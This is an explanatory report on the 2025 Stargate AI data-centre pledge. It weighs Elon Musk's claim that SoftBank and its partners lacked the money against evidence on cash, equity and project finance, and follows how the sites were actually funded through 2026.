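# The January 2025 Stargate announcement and Elon Musk's claim that its backers lacked the money

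## What was announced at the White House on 21 January 2025

Stargate is a programme to build very large data centres for OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The partners said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years through a new joint company, Stargate LLC. Within hours Elon Musk, who was advising Trump and owned a rival AI company, xAI, wrote that the partners did not have the money.

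Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had started the company with Musk and others in 2015, but he and Musk had since become enemies. Masayoshi Son, who founded SoftBank in 1981, has made and lost enormous sums on technology companies. A $20 million stake in the Chinese retailer Alibaba grew to $58 billion, while the office-sharing firm WeWork brought disastrous losses, according to VOA's *Trump, SoftBank CEO announce $100 billion investment in US* (2024). Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, was a longstanding ally of Trump. Oracle rents out computing power, but held only about 3% of that market against Microsoft's 20%, according to figures cited in Meyer's *Elon Musk fumes as Trump's Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman* (2025). The fourth investor, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, had no speaker at the event. It has invested in both OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Trump, a former property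 developer, described the data centres as "big, beautiful buildings".

Compute is the computing capacity that AI companies use to train their models and run them for customers. It comes from specialised chips, which draw so much electricity that the industry measures its largest sites by power, in gigawatts (billions of watts). *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computers at the programme's first data centre, in Abilene, Texas, can draw 0.824 gigawatts and that the site cost $31.2 billion. OpenAI now calls many data centres Stargate, whether or not they belong to Stargate LLC.

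Stargate LLC is a joint venture, a company that several firms own together. Such a company can pay for a building with equity, which is money the owners put in, or with debt, which is money it borrows. Owners with $2 billion could borrow another $8 billion and build a $10 billion data centre, if lenders trusted the project. But the company must repay lenders with interest before the owners receive anything, so the owners lose their money first if the project fails. If the data centre turned out to be worth only $7 billion, the owners would lose their entire $2 billion and the lenders would lose $1 billion.

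### Why OpenAI looked beyond Microsoft

Before 2024 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for capital and compute. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in it and had the exclusive right to supply its new computing capacity. OpenAI kept wanting more compute because it relied on AI scaling, the practice of improving models by using more compute. In autumn 2023 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for billions more. *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (2024) reports that Nadella was willing at first. Microsoft reconsidered after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November, even though he returned within five days.

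The name Stargate goes back to those talks. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Siegler in *The $500B Phone Call*, Altman and Nadella were already using it in late 2023 for $100 billion of new data centres, but Nadella decided after the firing not to pay for them. Gardizy and Efrati's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* (2024) first made the plan public on 29 March 2024. According to BusinessLIVE's *Microsoft and OpenAI are working on a new AI supercomputer* (2024), Stargate was to be the last and biggest of five phases of supercomputer building. It would launch in 2028, and Microsoft would probably pay for it. The expenses might exceed $115 billion, more than three times Microsoft's capital spending in the previous year. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*, Stargate might eventually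 need five gigawatts, and Microsoft's decision to go ahead would depend partly on how far OpenAI improved its models.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, since executives were apparently still planning a project in March 2024 that Nadella had turned down months earlier. Perhaps Microsoft never committed to it and gradually lost interest.

Meanwhile, OpenAI turned to Oracle, and in June 2024 the companies announced that OpenAI would run Microsoft's cloud software on computers in Oracle's data centres. That autumn OpenAI's leaders were complaining of slow deliveries, as Gardizy, Holmes and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Leaders Say Microsoft Isn't Moving Fast Enough to Supply Servers*. But Microsoft aimed to give OpenAI about 300,000 of Nvidia's newest processors in Wisconsin and Atlanta by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder, and Altman asked it to speed up the Wisconsin site. The shortage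 was relative to OpenAI's ambitions, as The Information reported in January 2025 that Altman was not getting enough capacity to stay ahead of his rivals.

### The wording of the pledge

According to an account quoted by Siegler, Altman, Son and Ellison spent the morning of the announcement in a Washington hotel suite with a draft of their statement. OpenAI and SoftBank jointly published the statement as *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025). The official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025), records what the men said that afternoon, which differs in places from the published statement.

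| | Written statement | Spoken at the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The company "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years | Son: "a goal". Trump: "$500 billion at least" |
| First money | "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately" | Son: much the same |
| Contracts | "as we finalize definitive agreements" | Son: "We signed", the day before |
| Jobs | "hundreds of thousands" | Altman: hundreds of thousands. Trump: over 100,000, "almost immediately" |

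The $500 billion was a pledge, a public statement of intended spending that binds nobody in law. Trump turned the intention into a minimum.

The word "immediately" applies only to the start of the spending, so the $100 billion is a less firm commitment than it sounds. OpenAI and SoftBank set no date for spending the whole sum and did not divide it into equity and debt. Some press coverage made the commitment sound firmer than it was. Meyer wrote of an "up-front investment" of $100 billion, which the partners had not promised. Fortune (2025) was closer to the announcement, reporting an initial $100 billion of private capital and a further $400 billion "expected".

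The partners named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the "initial equity funders" but gave no amounts; the press reported figures for their shares later that week. SoftBank had "financial responsibility", OpenAI had "operational responsibility", and Son would be chairman. The partners did not define either phrase. "Financial responsibility" could mean that SoftBank would provide the money or that it would raise it from others, and SoftBank would need to have the money itself only in the first case.

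Several partners also had more than one role. OpenAI was an owner and the operator, and it was also the customer, because the infrastructure was "for OpenAI". Oracle was both an investor and a technology partner. Microsoft, Nvidia and Arm, a chip designer that SoftBank controls, were technology partners only.

Nobody gave a figure in gigawatts at the announcement, either in writing or in speech. By July 2025 the programme had a physical target as well as a financial one, and Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape* described the programme as a commitment to 10 gigawatts.

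It was unclear what the partners had signed. Altman phoned Trump on the Friday before the inauguration and told him that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal, according to Kang and Metz in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*. Son told Trump on the Tuesday that they had signed on the Monday. But OpenAI and SoftBank said in a statement that same Tuesday that they were still finalizing definitive agreements, the detailed contracts that normally follow an outline deal. Most likely, the partners had signed an outline but had not yet settled the binding terms. They published neither the outline nor the contracts, so outsiders could not tell which sums, if any, were secured, meaning in hand or promised under a signed contract.

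The jobs figures had even less support. Nobody explained how the partners had counted the jobs or whether they would last. Abilene was to employ nearly 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Converge Digest, so 100,000 jobs would require about twenty such sites, all at peak employment at the same time. Jobs at suppliers would add to the total, but Meyer expected many, if not most, of the jobs to end when construction did.

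### From $100 billion to $500 billion

Five weeks earlier, on 16 December 2024, Son had stood beside Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and promised that SoftBank would invest $100 billion in the United States over four years and create 100,000 jobs. Trump asked him in front of the cameras to make it $200 billion. Son laughed and said he would "try", VOA reported, and Trump replied, "All right. $200 billion."

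At the White House, Son said that he had offered $100 billion in December, that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and that he had now come back with $500 billion. By this account, the $500 billion was the original promise increased fivefold. A few minutes later, Trump described the $500 billion as coming "in addition to a separate pledge between $100 and $200 billion" from Son, which would bring the total to between $600 billion and $700 billion. Nobody at the event reconciled the two accounts. The pledges also had different backers. SoftBank had made the December promise alone, while the $500 billion pledge came from a company with four investors that could also borrow.

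Son had made Trump a similar promise in December 2016, when he pledged $50 billion and 50,000 jobs. Trump said in 2024 that SoftBank had kept its word in every respect. KSL's *Trump, SoftBank CEO announce $100B US investment*, a Reuters report, agrees that SoftBank eventually spent the money but leaves open whether the jobs appeared. VOA was more sceptical, reporting that the total is hard to reach without counting more than $20 billion that SoftBank had put into the telephone company Sprint in 2013. There are no agreed rules for what counts towards such a pledge, so whoever makes it can later include spending that would have happened anyway.

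### What existed before Trump took office

Part of Stargate was already under construction when it was announced. The developer Crusoe (2024) had announced the Abilene data centre in July 2024, with a first phase of 200 megawatts and plans for 1.2 gigawatts. Construction had begun that June, according to Crusoe (2025), and the first two buildings had financing by October, according to the law firm Paul Hastings (2024). Data Center Dynamics reported that, under the original arrangement, Oracle would lease the site and provide it to Microsoft, which would then provide it to OpenAI. Siegler adds that Musk had earlier backed out of a deal to use Oracle's Abilene project for xAI because he thought it would take too long.

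Ellison said that ten buildings were under construction at Abilene and that the number would rise to twenty, but builders had started only two. He may have been counting buildings that were still only planned. Work on another six began in March 2025, according to Converge Digest, and the campus now has eight.

Kang and Metz found that the partnership had been in the works for months before Trump took office, and that Altman and his partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take the credit. OpenAI had been courting Trump since well before the election, as part of an approach to both parties. In June 2024 two of its executives met him in a Las Vegas hotel, demonstrated an unreleased video generator and argued for building data centres to beat China.

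Ellison, Son and Altman each told Trump that Stargate depended on him. Ellison said that without Trump it "would simply be impossible". Son said they would not have decided to do it unless Trump had won, and Altman said they "wouldn't be able to do this without you". This is untrue for Abilene, where the first buildings had financing, builders and an intended user before the November election.

The claim has some merit for the larger plan. Siegler writes that a $100 billion project would need foreign investment, that this worried the Biden administration, and that the partners therefore waited. This is consistent with a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished, which says Biden's limits on chip exports had frustrated Altman's efforts to build in the Middle East and attract money from there. MGX is a Middle Eastern investor. Trump's victory, and the help with power and land that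 the partners could expect from him, may have made the bigger sum easier to raise. None of this reporting shows that the plan would have failed under another president.

### Microsoft gives up exclusivity

OpenAI could not have joined Stargate on these terms without Microsoft's consent. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft (2025) disclosed that it had exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal. OpenAI would have to offer Microsoft the work first, and could go to another supplier if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training models. Meyer inferred that Microsoft had been offered the Stargate work and had turned it down.

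The rest of Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was to stay in place until 2030. Microsoft could still use OpenAI's technology in its own products, the two companies shared revenue, and outside developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy Azure capacity. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal as well in October 2025, when OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Under a later amendment, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner.

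Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI in that fiscal year alone, so a lack of cash does not explain why it stayed out of the funding. It had apparently limited how much it would risk on one customer. OpenAI could now build beyond that limit, but it had to find someone else to pay. SoftBank became responsible for finding the money, replacing Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, which had been the likely payer for the 2024 version of Stargate.

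## Musk's claim, Altman's answer and the finances known at the time

Shortly before midnight Eastern time on Tuesday 21 January, Musk wrote of Stargate's backers on X, which he owns, "They don't actually have the money." Just before 1 a.m. he added, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." The times come from Quartz. Musk did not name his source or give any evidence.

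On Wednesday, Altman first replied that he respected Musk's accomplishments and thought him "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time". Later that day he wrote that Musk was "wrong, as you surely know", and asked whether he wanted to visit the first site, where work had already begun. He added that what is great for the country "isn't always what's optimal for your companies", and that he hoped Musk would mostly put America first in his new role. *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also cites a Washington Post report that Altman told OpenAI's staff to "simply ignore" the criticism.

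The invitation did not answer Musk's claim about SoftBank's funds, because a building site in Texas does not show that SoftBank had the money. The first buildings there already had financing before the announcement. On 12 February 2025 a journalist asked SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, whether SoftBank had arranged finance for the Texas data centre. Goto replied that the company had not finalised any sites, according to SoftBank's *Q3 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

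White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt defended the deal on Fox News on Wednesday, saying Americans should take the president's and the chief executives' word for it. *Trump staffers are reportedly ‘furious’ with Elon Musk* (Nolan, 2025) relays Politico's report that some of Trump's staff were privately "furious" with Musk. One Trump ally complained that Musk had abused his closeness to the president and that the president had no leverage over him.

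Trump seemed unbothered. When reporters pressed him on Thursday 23 January about whether the partners had the money, he said, "I don't know if they do". He added that they were putting up the money, the government was putting up nothing, and they were "very rich people, so I hope they do". Two days earlier he had called $500 billion a minimum. He put Musk's criticism down to hatred of "one of the people in the deal", evidently Altman, and said he had certain hatreds too, according to Saudi Gazette's *Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of AI announcement* (2025), a reprint of a CNN report.

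At the World Economic Forum in Davos that week, CNBC asked Nadella about Musk's claim. He said he was not particularly familiar with the details of what the others were investing, but "all I know is I'm good for my $80 billion", meaning Microsoft's capital spending for the year. Musk reposted the clip and commented that Nadella "definitely does have the money". Nadella replied that the money was for building useful things and "not about hyping AI" (Pringle, 2025, *Satya Nadella says he’s ’good for $80 billion’*).

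By then the argument had moved away from SoftBank's finances. Musk was calling Altman a liar and reposting his old criticisms of Trump. Altman wrote that watching Trump more carefully had changed his view of him, and that Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways".

### What each man stood to gain

When Musk made the claim, he was a government official, a competitor of OpenAI and a litigant against it. He ran the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's new cost-cutting office, and had a White House office and email address. Data Center Dynamics remarked that senior White House staff seldom contradict their president's biggest announcements. Musk's company xAI had raised $6 billion at a $50 billion valuation the month before and was expanding its supercomputer in Memphis. xAI and OpenAI needed the same chips and approached some of the same investors, so doubts about Stargate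 could help xAI.

None of this disproves the claim, and Musk may have had a real source. Ellison was an old friend who had invested in X and once sat on Tesla's board. But Musk could also have made an educated guess from SoftBank's published quarterly accounts. He had particular reason to be careful with the word "secured", because the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of fraud after he wrote in 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He settled by paying $20 million and giving up Tesla's chairmanship, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025).

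Musk's quarrel with OpenAI went back to 2018 when, by OpenAI's account, he left after the company refused his offer to take control of it. He sued in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a nonprofit, then withdrew the suit and filed it again in August. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and Musk sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

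Altman needed people to believe the pledge. The partners intended to build largely with other people's money, and lenders, chip suppliers and power companies are more willing to sign if they expect the rest of the money to arrive. A presidential adviser such as Musk can bring about the shortfall he predicts by discouraging them. Altman therefore had to deny the claim whether or not it was accurate, so his denial is weak evidence against it. He had another reason to defend the project, because The Information reported that week that Stargate could help protect OpenAI against competitive, political and legal threats from Musk.

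### Cash in hand

Neither man explained what he meant by having the money. It could mean cash in the bank, equity committed by the owners, or the ability to borrow. The evidence available in January 2025 supports Musk's claim under some of these meanings but not others.

If he meant cash, he was right. Bloomberg put SoftBank's cash at $25 billion at the end of September, and *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump* (Nolan, 2025) cites $30 billion. SoftBank's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2025), published three weeks after the quarrel, gives ¥4.66 trillion for 31 December 2024, or $29.5 billion at SoftBank's own exchange rate.

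Much of that cash was in subsidiaries that had their own businesses to run. SoftBank's Japanese telecoms and internet companies held $12.0 billion, of which $3.1 billion belonged to a bank, and Arm held another $2.0 billion. The parent company, SoftBank Group Corp., held $9.6 billion. That is slightly under $10 billion, whereas Musk had written "well under". Someone may have told him roughly how much cash the parent had, but the match may also be a coincidence.

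"Secured" would normally also cover money promised under a signed contract. SoftBank had about $5.7 billion in unused credit lines and had recently arranged to borrow up to $5 billion more against its Arm shares. Together with the parent's cash, that makes about $20 billion, at least twice Musk's figure. Musk might instead have meant money SoftBank had set aside specifically for Stargate. In that case he was probably right, because on 12 February Goto still could not give a site, size or financing structure for the first project.

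The other backers could not have made up the difference in cash. OpenAI was losing money and had raised only about $20 billion in total, some of it as cloud computing credits, according to Data Center Dynamics. Oracle had about $11 billion in cash, by Siegler's count. The first stage was to cost $100 billion. Excluding MGX, the backers' total was about $60 billion, even counting all the money OpenAI had ever raised and all the cash in SoftBank's subsidiaries.

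The chip and data centre research firm SemiAnalysis reached a similar view within two days. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (2025) that Musk and Altman were both "right to some extent", because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the computers but the Texas site was under construction. They judged that only the first phase was certain, and that it would use only part of the $100 billion.

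However, cash on hand is a demanding test, because companies rarely have the full price of a construction programme in the bank before they start. The partners had four years to raise the rest, and CNN noted that they could borrow or bring in more investors.

### Committed equity

The best evidence on equity came from Altman. According to The Information, he told colleagues on the Wednesday of the quarrel that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion to Stargate LLC and that OpenAI would hold about 40% of it. His remarks implied that SoftBank would hold the same share. Some accounts of the report say the two smaller investors, Oracle and MGX, would put in $7 billion each, while Data Center Dynamics says $7 billion between them.

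| | Oracle and MGX: $7 billion each | Oracle and MGX: $7 billion combined |
|---|---|---|
| Total equity | $52 billion | $45 billion |
| Share of the first $100 billion | 52% | 45% |
| Share of $500 billion | 10.4% | 9% |
| Other money needed per dollar of equity, to reach $500 billion | $8.60 | $10.10 |

If $19 billion bought exactly 40%, the total equity would be $47.5 billion, which is between the two reported totals and slightly closer to the lower one, so the 40% stakes don't establish which total is correct. Under either total, the equity would cover about half of the first $100 billion and about a tenth of the full $500 billion pledge. The partners would need the remaining $448 billion to $455 billion from lenders, new investors or their own future earnings.

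The equity may not have been secure either. OpenAI's $19 billion, one of the two largest contributions, was nearly as much as the company had raised since its founding, and Data Center Dynamics expected it to sell shares or borrow to pay.

SoftBank was better placed. Its policy was to keep enough cash to repay all bonds falling due over the next two years, or ¥2.1 trillion (about $13 billion). Goto put its "cash position" at ¥5 trillion (about $32 billion), a generous measure that includes money SoftBank could borrow against its Arm shares. That left about $18 billion above the minimum, so SoftBank could have paid nearly all of its reported share at once without breaking its policy, if it had invested in nothing else. It would have been investing much faster than before, since the parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries had invested less than $3 billion in the last nine months of 2024.

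In this sense, Musk's claim was too strong about SoftBank, though fairer as applied to OpenAI, which he had not singled out.

### The ability to borrow

The partners always intended to use some outside money. Two days after the announcement, Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that part of the first $100 billion would be debt from outside lenders and that SoftBank would be responsible for raising it. This helps clarify what SoftBank's "financial responsibility" meant. The other $400 billion would come from existing investors, new investors and lenders.

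Goto explained the method in more detail on 12 February. SoftBank would treat each data centre as a separate project with its own financing. Cautious investors would buy senior debt, which the project repays first but which pays a lower return. Investors who wanted a higher return would buy riskier debt that the project repays later. The four partners would put in the equity, which ranks last and might be 10% to 20% of the cost, depending on the project. The loans would be non-recourse, meaning that if a project failed, its lenders could claim the project's assets but could not pursue SoftBank for the rest.

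This makes Musk's figure of "well under $10B" look much less damaging. Equity of 10% to 20% would be $10 billion to $20 billion for the first $100 billion of projects. If SoftBank provided 40% of that equity, its share would be $4 billion to $8 billion, so the amount Musk cited might have been enough for the first stage. For the full $500 billion, SoftBank's share would be $20 billion to $40 billion, spread over several years.

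Goto's percentages seem inconsistent with the figures in The Information. If the partners had committed $45 billion to $52 billion for the first $100 billion, equity would have been about half of the cost, far more than Goto described. The same sum would be about 10% of $500 billion, which fits his lower figure. Altman may have been describing equity for the whole programme, or the partners may not have settled how much equity to contribute. Goto said that SoftBank had not yet set the numbers.

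The plan depended on heavy borrowing. Goto put the world market for project finance at $350 billion to $380 billion a year, based on 2022 and 2023. If equity covered 10% of the cost, a $500 billion programme over four years would need more than $110 billion of debt each year, or roughly 30% of that market. Project finance has long funded power stations and telephone networks, but Goto acknowledged that AI infrastructure was still new to these lenders, who would have to decide for themselves what return to expect.

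There were reasons to think SoftBank could do it. Son had raised most of the $100 billion Vision Fund, a technology investment fund, from outside investors during Trump's first term. SoftBank could also borrow against its assets, including about 90% of Arm, whose shares were worth about $160 billion in total, according to Bloomberg. By SoftBank's own measure, its debts were 12.9% of the value of its holdings, and its policy allowed up to 25%. It could therefore borrow roughly another $26 billion within that limit, which was plenty for its equity in the early projects but far too little to replace the outside lenders if they decided not to lend.

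Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said in a television interview on 22 January that the financial backing was "quite solid". He may have known more than outsiders did about SoftBank's plans, but he was not neutral, because SoftBank controlled Arm and Arm expected to sell designs for the processors that would work alongside Stargate's AI chips. Bloomberg warned that heavy borrowing could lead investors to demand higher interest on SoftBank's future bonds. It also noted that companies had previously made Trump grand investment promises that came to little, such as Foxconn's plan for a huge factory campus in Wisconsin.

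In January 2025, outsiders could not know whether lenders would provide the money, and the partners may not have known either. When a television reporter asked Goto to respond to Musk, Goto said he would rather wait and see, and that SoftBank had long experience of project finance. He added that SoftBank should probably slow the project down if debt proved hard to raise.

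## How the data centres were paid for, 2025 to 2026

As far as anyone has reported, Stargate LLC never had a data centre to finance, so lenders never had to decide whether to back it. In June 2025 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that the partners had not yet formed the company. A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that it had not completed any data centre deals. In February 2026 The Information, citing three people involved, reported that it still had no staff and was developing no data centres. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* relays the report's description of the joint company as a "shelved idea".

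OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had been arguing over who was responsible for what and how to structure the venture, both of which they had left unsettled when they announced it.

OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders did not want to finance billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Musk had aimed his claim at SoftBank rather than OpenAI. OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and dealt with each separately.

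All three companies declined to comment on the report. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had given a more flattering explanation at Davos, saying that OpenAI deliberately works with partners to protect its balance sheet. Both accounts may be true, since a company that lenders have refused has good reason to use partners who can borrow.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun using the name Stargate for more than Stargate LLC. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published in the same week as the Journal's report, describes Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". It includes OpenAI's data centre deals with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, as well as foreign investment in American infrastructure. Even Microsoft, which had not funded Stargate LLC, would provide some of its cloud services "through Stargate".

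Under this definition, almost any data centre that OpenAI uses can be a Stargate site. The Journal described a project that was struggling to start, but it was writing about the joint company. OpenAI was referring to the sites when it said, within days, that it expected to exceed its original commitment.

### Who pays at Abilene

OpenAI uses the data centre at Abilene, but neither it nor Stargate LLC paid to build it. The developer, Crusoe, owns the project with outside investors. By May 2025 they had raised about $15 billion in equity and debt, including a $2.3 billion loan from JPMorgan. That money pays for the buildings and their power supply. Oracle leases the site for 15 years, installs Nvidia chips there and sells the compute to OpenAI, which pays from its revenue and the money it raises from investors.

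| | Pays for | Gets the money from | Loses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe and its co-owners | Buildings and power supply | Their own equity, and loans | Construction runs late or over budget |
| Lenders to the project | Part of the building cost | Depositors and investors | Oracle stops paying rent and the site is worth less than the loan |
| Oracle | Rent and chips | Earnings, new shares, bonds and suppliers' credit | OpenAI stops paying for compute |
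| OpenAI | Compute | Customers and investors | It earns too little from the compute |

Oracle is the most exposed. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, and it would own many chips that lose value as newer ones come out. It could look for other customers, but OpenAI would be most likely to fail when demand for AI was weak everywhere.

Oracle's position also helps explain why banks would lend at Abilene but not to OpenAI directly. The project's lenders depend first on rent from Oracle, an established company with large profits. OpenAI's weak credit matters to them only if its failure causes Oracle to fail too.

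In the larger agreement that followed, Oracle passed some of the construction risk to its customer. According to The Decoder, the two companies share any extra costs from delays or overruns, as well as any savings.

### Announced, contracted, financed and operating

In July 2025 the two companies announced the larger agreement, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several American locations. OpenAI said that, with Abilene, it now had more than 5 gigawatts "under development", enough for over 2 million chips. Only a small part of that capacity existed at the time. Oracle had delivered the first racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips to Abilene in June, and OpenAI had recently begun running early work on them.

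In the same post, OpenAI added a capacity target to its January pledge, which it now described as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. That works out at $50 billion per gigawatt. If building cost less than that, OpenAI could meet the capacity target without spending the full $500 billion.

In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy $300 billion of compute over about five years, starting in 2027, under its agreement with Oracle. That is an average of $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. A contract is much firmer than a pledge, because Oracle can sue if OpenAI does not pay. But OpenAI's ability to pay still depended on revenue that mostly did not exist in 2025.

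Later that September, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites. They put the total at nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, and said they expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025. A site in Michigan raised the announced total to over 8 gigawatts in October. The companies missed the year-end target. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not get commitments for 10 gigawatts from Oracle and SoftBank in time. OpenAI turned to Amazon, Google, the chipmaker AMD and the chip start-up Cerebras to make up the difference.

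Nvidia and OpenAI announced a 10-gigawatt partnership in September 2025, but by February 2026 it was not going ahead in the form they had described. Construction began in October 2025 at a 1-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, after OpenAI and SoftBank settled a dispute about control. OpenAI would sign a long-term lease and control the design, while SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy, would develop and own the site. This was close to the division of labour the partners had sketched for Stargate LLC, but without the joint company.

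The largest deal came in August 2026, a 10-gigawatt lease in Ohio that is as big as the whole pledge as OpenAI restated it. Nvidia reportedly provided a backstop, a guarantee to pay the rent if OpenAI, the tenant, cannot. Landlords and their lenders ask for such guarantees when they doubt that the tenant's promise is enough. Nvidia has a reason to give one because it may well supply the site's chips. But if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would have to pay OpenAI's rent while also losing a major customer.

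| Stage | Capacity of Stargate sites |
|---|---|
| Announced | Over 8 gigawatts by October 2025, and another 10 in Ohio in 2026 |
| Contracted | Abilene, 4.5 gigawatts more from Oracle, and the reported leases in Milam County (1 gigawatt) and Ohio (10) |
| Financed | Abilene and, by Oracle's account, the rest of its OpenAI contract |
| Operating | Up to about 0.8 gigawatts at Abilene, by Epoch AI's estimate |

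The gap between the first and last rows exists partly because data centres take years to build and the four-year programme runs until January 2029. But in the autumn of 2026, almost halfway through the programme, Abilene was running less than a tenth of the promised 10 gigawatts.

### Oracle's "fully funded" contract

On 20 November 2026 Oracle said that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), Oracle had raised about $9.9 billion from new shares and about $10 billion from bonds earlier that month, after fees. Some of the rest was to come from vendor financing, in which suppliers in effect lend Oracle the price of their equipment. Oracle said this financing was already in place.

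Much of this is secured funding in the strict sense, because the $20 billion is in hand. Investors supplied it while AI shares were falling, but they required interest of between 7% and 8.65% on the bonds, which comes to at least $700 million a year on $10 billion.

Oracle's plan also leaves little room for cost overruns. At an investor day in October, it promised to raise no more than $20 billion from the markets during its fiscal years 2027 to 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. It used up that allowance within a week. It does not expect its operations to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of fiscal 2028, roughly the first half of calendar 2028. If costs overrun before then, Oracle will have to rely on suppliers or customers to help cover them, or break its promise to shareholders.

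Oracle's plan already relies on some customers to provide their own hardware or pay in advance, which reduces the cash Oracle needs. If OpenAI is one of those customers, it is providing part of the funding for its own contract.

Oracle says it can afford to build what it promised, but OpenAI must still find the $300 billion to pay for it. The Abilene site was close to completion in November, while the next large Texas site, in Shackelford County, had all its permits. Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips within weeks.

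### SoftBank's money

SoftBank found very large sums after January 2025, but put most of the money into OpenAI's shares rather than Stargate LLC. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. It eventually supplied $30 billion of this itself, completing the payment that December. OpenAI reportedly meant to spend about $18 billion of the $40 billion on Stargate. That is nearly all of the $19 billion that Altman had said OpenAI would commit to Stargate LLC, so SoftBank would in effect have financed most of OpenAI's share as well as its own.

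In early 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI. That brought its commitments to OpenAI over little more than a year to $60 billion, about six times the cash the parent company held when Musk made his claim.

SoftBank raised the money for its OpenAI shares by selling assets and borrowing. It sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025, and $9.2 billion of shares in the telephone company T-Mobile US over the preceding months. It also borrowed against its shares in Arm. In March 2026 it took out a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a borrower expects to repay by selling assets or taking out longer-term loans. The size of that loan suggests that lenders trusted SoftBank far more than Musk did. It also means SoftBank paid for the shares largely with money it must soon repay or refinance.

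Buying the shares with a bridge loan was riskier for SoftBank than the non-recourse project loans Goto had described in February 2025, because SoftBank must repay the bridge loan whatever happens to OpenAI. Its investment also depends on the same forecasts as Oracle's contract. If investors lost faith in AI, SoftBank's holdings would fall in value just as OpenAI needed more money from SoftBank to pay Oracle.

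SoftBank's shares rose 92% in 2025, but by 11 November 2026 they had fallen by more than half from their June peak, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026), a Dow Jones report.

### Musk's later claims

Musk repeated his claim in July 2025, as reports spread that Stargate LLC had made little progress. The reports gave his claim some support, but they attributed the delay to disputes between the partners, and without an agreed project the company had little to spend money on.

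On Friday 6 November 2026, Musk made the more specific accusation that SoftBank was defaulting on its turbine orders. He was replying on X to his former aide Katie Miller, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *马斯克：软银在违约涡轮机订单* (2026). Miller had shared the news that ING, a Dutch bank, was planning to sell about $500 million of data centre loans, including a $25 million loan connected with a Stargate site in New Mexico. Developers buy gas turbines to generate electricity because the grid often cannot supply a large data centre soon enough. SoftBank planned 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation for its Ohio campus alone.

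As in January 2025, Musk offered no evidence. *马斯克突爆孙正义猛料* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reported that neither SoftBank nor the main turbine makers had responded two days later. It added that in May an SB Energy spokesperson had said the company had secured enough turbine capacity from GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, and other suppliers. SoftBank then rejected the accusation, saying "This is simply not correct at all", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*.

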